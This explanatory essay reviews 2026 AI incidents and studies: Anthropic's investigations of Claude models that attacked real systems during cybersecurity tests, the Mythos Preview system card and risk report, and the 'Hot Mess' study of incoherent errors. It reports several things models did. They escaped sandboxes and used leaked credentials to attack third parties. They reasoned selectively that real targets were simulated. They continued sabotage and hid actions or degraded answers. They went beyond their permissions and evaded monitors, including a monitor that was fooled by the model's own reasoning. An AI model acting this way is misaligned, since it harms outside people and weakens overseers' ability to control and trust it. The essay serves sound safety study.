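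Mythos 5 spent most of the run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions, trying to get an account. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed for an email address. It eventually found another way and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

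### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had been told they were offline, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic criticized the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone, but saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

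A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two suspected alignment failures, biased reasoning and recklessness, while saying several questions were still open. The September assessment confirmed both failures. In biased reasoning, a model reads the evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

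Anthropic based its July verdict largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The new evidence came mostly from experiments on the transcripts.

### Could the model tell that the internet was real?

Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that a check on PyPI's registration page seemed like the real internet, and that publishing the package there would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". One action later, it rejected the idea. It didn't recognize the certificate authorities that vouched for its secure connections, though they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that somebody had staged them. When the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

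Written reasoning can show that a model considered an idea, but models don't write down everything that influences them. Anthropic therefore also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 percent.

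This makes a lack of skill an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove bias by itself. The fresh copies hadn't read a prompt saying that there was no internet access, and someone who has good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence than someone who has no expectations. Suppose the prompt justified 99 percent confidence in a simulation, and each new observation was twice as likely on the real internet. After $n$ independent observations, the odds that the internet is real are

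$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} = \frac{2^n}{99}.$$

Seven observations are enough to make it more likely than not that the internet is real, and after twenty the odds that it is real are more than 10,000 to 1. The prompt could therefore excuse the model's belief at the start, but hardly after hundreds of results.

The calculation fails if the simulation is so complete that every observation would look the same either way, because then no evidence can change the odds. But a security exercise is far less likely to use a perfect copy of the internet than an ordinary simulated network, so a careful reasoner would start with much less confidence in the perfect copy. A careful reasoner would also run some tests, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

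### Would the truth have stopped it?

As with the cleaning robot and the vase, investigators can give the system the missing knowledge and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this by resampling, which means editing what the model has just seen at a chosen point in the transcript and restarting it from there.

The researchers added technical details suggesting that the registry was real, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. Its actions hardly changed. It went beyond its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay inside, in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the added details. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

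Telling the model plainly that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica, worked much better. When the researchers added a line saying this, the model never went on with its original plan. In 22 percent of these reruns, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

These results fit neither indifference to harm nor a sensible weighing of risks. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the target is real, $b$ the value of continuing and $h$ the harm done if the target is real. An agent that weighs the two continues only when

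$$b > ph,$$

so it should become more reluctant as $p$ rises. An agent that gave the harm no weight would have continued even when it knew the truth. Mythos 5 behaved more as if harm counted only once it was certain. For a system with that rule, the bias in its reasoning and its recklessness reinforce each other, because the reasoning never has to prove that the target is simulated. It only has to keep some doubt alive. The experiments did not measure $p$ directly, though, so the added evidence may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed.

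The model also seems to keep going partly because it has already started. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time right after reading the reminder, but only 40 percent of the time three turns later. Without a reminder, it never stopped. If the model had simply not known the limits, it should have kept respecting them once it learned them.

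Resampling has two weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the results of the restarted model's actions, and these may not have been entirely realistic. The restarted model also started from a transcript in which it was already misbehaving, which may have encouraged it to continue. Both problems affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between edited and unedited versions.

### Questions, and a look inside the model

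The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 percent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online, even though the evidence had been getting stronger throughout.

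In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. The questioner pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model called its figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most, though it had learned nothing new. In cases where it had first admitted some chance of harm, it responded to this kind of challenge by claiming certainty 56 percent of the time, and it stopped or scaled back its actions 7 percent of the time.

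Answers like these depend heavily on the wording of the question. In one comparison, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. So at least some of its answers left out part of what it believed, though the experiment can't show which ones.

Interpretability methods try to avoid this problem by examining the numbers inside the network. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Of the 234 actions where the model's text called the environment simulated, 44 had an internal description suggesting that the environment was real. Another tool showed that words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more active inside the model when it described the environment as a simulation, although it wrote nothing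 to suggest doubt.

This is the weakest part of the evidence. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate description can be ambiguous. Some descriptions portrayed the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have summarized that text. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive.

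Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This ranking is debatable, since trusting the written reasoning led to the July verdict. The comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts seem stronger, because they show what the model does without requiring it to describe its own motives. Anthropic also has more confidence in comparisons than in single percentages, because other language models did most of the scoring, and a scorer that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both conditions.

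### Three models with different excuses

The other models held different false beliefs, and different corrections stopped them.

| Model | What its reasoning said about the target | What changed little | What reliably stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The registry was simulated | Stronger signs that it was real | A plain statement that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | A record showing an established business | A note forbidding access |
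| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines belonged to other contestants | Seeing a real company's name | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real |

Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked this company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. When asked at various points, it said that the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it was authorized to access the system 75 percent of the time. When the researchers then asked who had authorized it, it always answered that nobody had.

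More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect if the model already knew. Evidence about permission changed its behavior a great deal. With the unedited transcript, the model took some action against the company in about 69 percent of reruns. A banner on the site prohibiting access cut this to about 23 percent, nearly all of which involved reading without changing anything, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 was careless because it almost never raised the question of permission itself, but when given the missing information, it responded much as a mistaken system should.

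The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It broke into a neighbouring system, but later noticed the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

In July Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for cautious optimism, since the most recent of the three models had behaved best. The reruns made it look more like luck. Restarted at the moment when it had recognized the company, the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within a hundred actions would be

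$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

If whatever made the model continue once would make it continue again, the chances are not independent, and it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know whether this or independence is closer to the truth.

Still, the research model behaved differently from Mythos 5. It admitted at least some bias every time the researchers confronted it. When they gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target had gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, had tried to quit on its own initiative. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it asked to end the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a third party's system. Some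 of the harm therefore came from models that had no way to stop and kept looking for something to attack.

### What outside investigators found

Anthropic was investigating its own products. It signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but a search in early December 2026 found no results from that investigation. In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and does not answer the same questions as the investigation.

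The best outside evidence comes from a different incident with the same model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

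To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary that the model used to resume its work after a long stretch. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every rerun. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

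This result looks worse than Anthropic's, in which a plain statement stopped the model. The difference may come partly from timing. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest result and followed the model for five turns, while the institute put the information in a summary and gave the model up to 50 turns. If a reminder loses much of its effect after three turns, a warning in a summary could easily weaken long before the run ends.

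Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so finding it should not have changed the odds. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

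Other models had milder versions of the same fault. Six of the seven models the institute tested this way often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

### How often newer models do the same

A handful of transcripts can't show how common such behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. It also tested how often models tried to escape a sandbox during ordinary technical work that they could not complete inside it.

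| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first column, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are at about 30 percent. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as rates for real use. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give models impossible tasks with unclear limits.

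A further problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated, correctly this time, that either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. A model that does harm only in simulations, and can reliably recognize them, would be much less worrying, but the original incidents show that Mythos 5 could not reliably recognize them.

The UK institute ran a similar evaluation of 100 scenarios and recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to one. Mythos 5 reached that last stage in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs, so their lower rates may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Astra's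 figure is hard to interpret too, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results it received were fabricated.

Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and did far less harm, so training can outweigh the effect of greater capability. But when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 abandoned an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. A model that stops only for such reasons will go further once it is skilled enough to get past them, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain why attacks became more frequent from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

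### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic did not find a single cause. One possible cause is training, which takes place largely in simulations. There, a model that assumed it was in a simulation was usually right and was not penalized for treating that assumption as settled. On the real internet, the same habit led to a false belief. The habit resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level, except that it affects what the model believes as well as what it does.

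Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 3 percent of training episodes. Most commonly, the model reasoned that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not rewarding the habit.

There is stronger evidence about a set of exercises that Anthropic developed but left out of Mythos 5's training. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some of the exercises and another without them. Early signs suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. It now considers this a mistake.

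In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. These averages come from only 12 scenarios, but they suggest that a model's tendency to persist affects how it interprets evidence. The choice also shows how designers can trade a little caution for a model that users like better without knowing how much caution they are giving up.

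### A false belief with a motive behind it

Christiano's split between motive and competence is hard to apply when motives influence beliefs. His shopper buys apples because of an honest error about what H likes. Suppose instead that the shopper is eager to get home, the apple stall is close by, and he persuades himself on the way there that H has always liked apples. He would still buy oranges if H telephoned to ask for them, but he holds this false belief because he did not try hard enough to find out what H wanted.

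Mythos 5 resembles this second shopper. Its belief was false, and a plain correction at the right moment could stop it, which points to a mistake. But the belief also seems to have depended on what it allowed the model to do, which points to a wrong motive. Nothing suggests that the model wanted to harm the security company, and it never stopped working on its assigned exercise. It gave more weight to finishing the exercise, and less to the risk to outsiders, than its designers intended.

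Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would probably call this misalignment, because their definition covers even an instinctive bias from training. Opus 4.7's behavior is closer to a mistake, since telling it it had no permission usually stopped the attack. The research model's behavior falls somewhere between the two.

The direction of the errors is the strongest reason to suspect a motive. Ordinary confusion should sometimes lead a model to mistake a simulated system for a real one and stop too early. In these incidents the errors all went the other way. One model thought its target was fake, another thought it was real but authorized, and each conclusion allowed the attack to continue. But Anthropic found these cases by searching for harm, which would have missed a model that wrongly stopped. The prompts also gave the models a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. These objections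 apply less to the UK experiments, because several models answered the same question and some leaned towards the convenient answer much more than others.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by reversing the incentive, giving a model the same mixed evidence but a task it can finish only if its surroundings are real. A model that honestly overestimates how likely it is to be in a simulation would still say its surroundings were simulated, while one that believes whatever lets it finish would now find the evidence that they are real convincing.

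The answer matters for prevention because better information is enough to prevent an honest mistake, and some of Anthropic's changes supply it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. Testers should also confirm that an exercise has a solution, so that models are less likely to look for one elsewhere.

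Biased reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitors, a language model that reviews other models' work after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning beside them led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers gave it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent.

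## Claude Mythos Preview: fewer misaligned actions, higher risk

Months before it investigated Mythos 5, Anthropic described similar recklessness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model's *System Card* (7 April 2026), Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but believed that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

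The two judgements concern different things: how often the model does something unwanted, and how much harm to expect from it overall. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, though, calls the combination a puzzle that Anthropic does not really clarify.

### How often the model misbehaved

In one test, Anthropic gave its models a half-finished task that was hard to complete without side effects. The models had little time and nobody to ask. Mythos Preview did something destructive in 0.3 percent of cases and gave up without looking hard enough for a safe solution in another 0.5 percent. Every earlier model did much worse. *Overview*, an online summary of the card, compares the combined 0.8 percent with 25 percent for a model two generations older, but wrongly calls all of the 0.8 percent destructive.

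Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive and restarted them just before that point. Mythos Preview took destructive actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used.

Two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on one test. Outside testers gave the models a research project in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the work. The Mythos Preview versions continued the sabotage in 12 and 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6.

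In real use at Anthropic, automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. Even at that rate, a million outputs could contain up to a hundred attempts. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one of these versions to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told another version to break out of its sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It broke out and emailed the researcher, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

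Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Some of the incidents could have been mistakes. For example, the model may not have realized that its command would stop other people's evaluations. But in rare cases, earlier versions tried to hide what they had done. In one case that ignorance of the rule can't explain, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted must not be too accurate.

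### The mountain guide

Anthropic explained its two judgements by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more remote places. On any given climb, clients would still be safer with the experienced guide.

The card gives three ways in which greater capability raises the risk:

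- When a more capable model acts on a wrong goal or misunderstands a request, it can do more harm. Anthropic was especially concerned about Mythos Preview's skill at hacking.
- A more capable model often works in ways that an ordinary user finds harder to follow. One early version used a tool meant only for editing files to run whatever code it liked, which someone glancing at a list of edits could easily miss.
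- People can usefully give a more capable model more freedom and more powerful tools, so they have a reason to watch it less closely.

The comparison fits the third of these best. A guide's skill doesn't make a fall from the same ledge any worse, but a model's skill can make the same bad decision more harmful. A weak model that tries to leave its sandbox will probably fail, while a strong one may reach the internet.

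### When fewer failures mean more harm

The coding agent that moved from test copies to live data had a lower failure rate but more to lose from each failure. Mythos Preview adds a third factor, the amount of work people let it do unsupervised. Let $N$ be the number of unsupervised actions per day, $p$ the probability that an action goes wrong, and $h$ the average harm when it does. The expected harm per day is

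$$H = N \times p \times h.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. An old model takes 1,000 unsupervised actions a day, and one in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $100, so the expected harm is $100 a day. With a new model, only one action in 10,000 goes wrong, but its owner lets it take 5,000 unsupervised actions a day and each failure costs $1,000, so the expected harm rises to $500 a day.

Expected harm falls only if the failure rate drops by more than the combined increase in the other two factors, which here is fiftyfold. The table compares the new model with the old one under different assumptions.

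| Assumption | Failure rate | Unsupervised actions | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | ÷ 10 | × 5 | × 10 | × 5 |
| The model is much more reliable | ÷ 100 | × 5 | × 10 | × 0.5 |
| The owner allows no extra unsupervised actions | ÷ 10 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1 |
| Safeguards limit the damage | ÷ 10 | × 5 | × 1.5 | × 0.75 |

This leaves out the difficulty of checking the model's methods. Suppose people review the work afterwards and catch 90 percent of the old model's failures in time to prevent any harm, but only 80 percent of the new model's. The share they miss doubles, so expected harm rises tenfold instead of fivefold.

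A rise in the average harm per failure can also be misleading. Suppose an old model causes 99 failures that cost a dollar each and one that costs 1,000 dollars, and training then removes the 99 small ones. The average harm per failure rises from about 11 dollars to 1,000, but the total falls from 1,099 dollars to 1,000. So a model doesn't necessarily become more dangerous when its failures become rarer but worse on average. The case that Mythos Preview is riskier is stronger than this because it could do things that earlier models could not.

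### Attempt and success

On the same day, Anthropic published its risk report on Mythos Preview, which covers a narrower danger. A model that works inside a powerful organization might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might weaken safety research, hide a flaw in important code, or copy its own weights to an outside server. To do harm in one of these ways, it has to try and then succeed:

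$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Anthropic assessed the two parts separately, mostly in words such as "weak" and "moderate" rather than numbers. Evidence about the model's training and behaviour bears on the first part, and evidence about monitoring and security bears on the second.

Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, meaning harmful aims it would pursue consistently across many situations. It argued in part that the model was too bad at keeping secrets to have hidden such goals throughout its testing and internal use. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it reasoned at length in writing, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The argument still holds at that rate, but it will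 weaken as models get better at keeping secrets.

There were other reasons for caution. In about 29 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested. A technical error had exposed the model's private reasoning to the software that calculates rewards in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes, which may have affected how openly it reasons. Anthropic was only moderately confident that the model would not attempt any of the actions in question.

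Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Greater capability and greater uncertainty each account for much of the increase. Because Mythos Preview was such a large advance, Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models.

The model could also cause one of these outcomes without aiming for it. Anthropic's example is a model that starts an unmonitored copy of itself to get around a limit on its permissions. The company considered such an extreme side effect possible but unlikely.

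### How much of the risk is a choice?

The third mechanism depends on people, who have a reason to supervise a more capable model less but don't have to. If the owner gives the new model the same jobs, permissions and amount of review as the old one, the number of unsupervised actions doesn't rise. In the invented example, this is enough to keep expected harm at its old level.

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, largely because of the model's hacking skills. It urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse.

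Anthropic was less cautious about its own use of the model. It held back the first version from most internal work for a 24-hour review, but the review did not reveal the most worrying behaviour. The company later admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it began to use them. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Limiting the use of a more capable model means giving up some of the benefit it was built to provide.

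The system card is also inconsistent about what caused the incidents. Anthropic attributes the risk to greater capability and new uses "rather than to any regression in their alignment". Elsewhere, it says that slightly worse behaviour in earlier versions contributed to the number of incidents, though less than wider use did. Some of the incidents may therefore have been unrelated to greater capability.

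Better models can also prevent accidents. Anthropic has a Claude model check proposed changes to its code for errors and security flaws, and its partners use Mythos Preview to secure software that many other people rely on. If the new model in the invented example prevents 600 dollars of damage a day that the old one would have missed, its owner is better off overall, even though the model causes 400 dollars more harm. Anthropic's verdict covers only the harm a model causes, so it doesn't show whether using the model makes people safer.

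But the benefits have limits. A model that reviews another model's code may share its faults. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that models which rarely misbehave can supervise one another only if their failures are independent. Preventing many small accidents also doesn't make up for causing an irreversible one, unless one of the small accidents would have led to something equally bad.

### Later verdicts

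Anthropic's later system cards take the same approach but compare against different models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, rates the alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the July verdict for Opus 5 was also very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

These labels are hard to interpret because they have no numbers attached. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the summary had described the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed assessment called it "very low". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low".

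The August increase had a different reason from the one in April. Incidents in cybersecurity tests, such as Mythos 5's attack through a malicious package, had made Anthropic less certain about its models, though it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating.

The rating stayed at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer reckless actions and attributes the drop to both better alignment and stronger controls on destructive tools. However, Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos Preview at completing hidden tasks without being noticed, scoring 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on a test called LinuxArena.

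Anthropic had meanwhile switched to a stronger model for monitoring. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed in 22 percent of attempts without written reasoning and in 13.9 percent with it. Mythos Preview had gone unnoticed in 15 percent of attempts in both conditions against the old monitor. Without written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 therefore escaped notice more often than Mythos Preview had, even though the monitor was stronger.

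This supports the April risk report's point that safeguards have to improve faster to keep risk low as capability grows. Anthropic expected to rate a much more capable model as riskier than Mythos Preview, even if it had the same tendencies. Gradual improvements in safeguards may not be enough if behaviour changes suddenly at some level of capability, as it did in the traffic simulation. The August report lists this possibility among its limitations.

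Comparing each model only with the one before it could also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten new models were 10 percent riskier than the last, no single increase would look serious, but the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in September by comparing Mythos 5.1's ability to evade oversight with that of Mythos Preview in April.

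## The "Hot Mess" study: consistent wrong goals or inconsistent errors

Many arguments about the dangers of AGI assume that a very capable system will steadily pursue one goal, which may be the wrong one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether current models fail this way. They found that the longer a model reasons or acts, the more of its error comes from inconsistency, meaning that it gets different results when it repeats the same task. They take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down.

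### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and somebody asks two models for its length many times. One model always answers 110. The other answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both are always ten metres out, so both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, because its average answer is wrong. The second model's average answer is exactly right, so its error is all variance, which measures how far the answers spread around their own average. In general,

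$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The first model has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has an error-incoherence of 1.

The same formula works for software tests, if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. When a model passes a particular test in a share $p$ of its attempts, the formula becomes

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

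Dividing the variance by the error gives $p$, so the error-incoherence for a single test is the pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that the model would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again.

This measure is narrower than its name suggests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. If those nine runs count as failures, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or about 0.79. By this measure the model was a hot mess, yet in the worst run it worked persistently on an attack. The software on the 737 MAX, by contrast, would have pushed the nose down every time it received the same false reading, so its error-incoherence was zero, although it had no wrong goal. The split between bias and variance therefore doesn't show whether a system's failures came from a wrong goal or from mistakes.

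### What the researchers tested

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. These were leading reasoning models when the team did the work in the summer of 2025, but they are much weaker than the models behind the incidents of 2026.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects). They also repaired real software in the SWE-Bench benchmark and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would mind being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question or task. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers picked for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

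### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

For every task and model, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the inconsistent errors could come from difficulty rather than length. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half.

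*Another Short Critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess Paper* (2026) accepts this correlation but attributes it to the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to make only one of four answers look plausible, while a long argument could make a case for any of them, so longer attempts would spread over more answers whatever the model. This is a fair objection to the multiple-choice result, but it is less obvious how it would apply to software repair, where attempts with more actions were also less consistent.

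Longer reasoning does not seem to be harmful in itself. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence rose by a larger amount when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than it usually did on that question, which may be a sign that it was struggling.

The study did not test why this happens. One explanation it suggests is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. But consistent errors accumulate too, and in a simple model they do so faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a consistent error of 0.1, always in the same direction. After $n$ steps the variance is $n$ and the squared bias is $0.01n^2$, so

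$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{n}{n + 0.01n^2} = \frac{1}{1+0.01n}.$$

This falls from about 0.91 after ten steps to 0.09 after a thousand, the opposite of the "Hot Mess" study's finding. Accumulation can explain that finding only if the steps contain very little consistent error or early slips lead to larger ones.

Some evidence suggests that early slips do grow. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs in which an agent made at least one mistake during a long task. In 69.5 percent of them, the agent never recovered to solve the task, and in 72.6 percent it kept acting without correcting the mistake. Faulty reasoning or planning accounted for 46 percent of first mistakes. Faulty actions accounted for only 24 percent of first mistakes but 45 percent of all mistakes, so many of them probably resulted from an earlier bad plan. These figures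 concern recovery, though, not whether repeated attempts go wrong in different ways.

### Does size make errors more consistent?

The results on model size are less clear. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate overall. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on hard ones.

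A model can become more "incoherent" in this sense even as its bias and variance both fall. If its squared bias falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.2 to 0.1, its total error drops from 0.4 to 0.15, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

The best-known criticism of the study is *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which a user called RobertM posted on the discussion site LessWrong in the same month, February 2026. It argues that the paper selectively emphasized its results on model size. In another family of models, Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

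In reply, a member of the team defended a weaker claim, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The evidence supports this claim. It counts against the assumption that larger models will automatically fail more consistently, but it doesn't show that they will fail less consistently.

### A model trained to imitate an optimizer

To study goal pursuit more directly, the researchers trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. After training, the researchers ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with the network's own predictions determining where it moved next.

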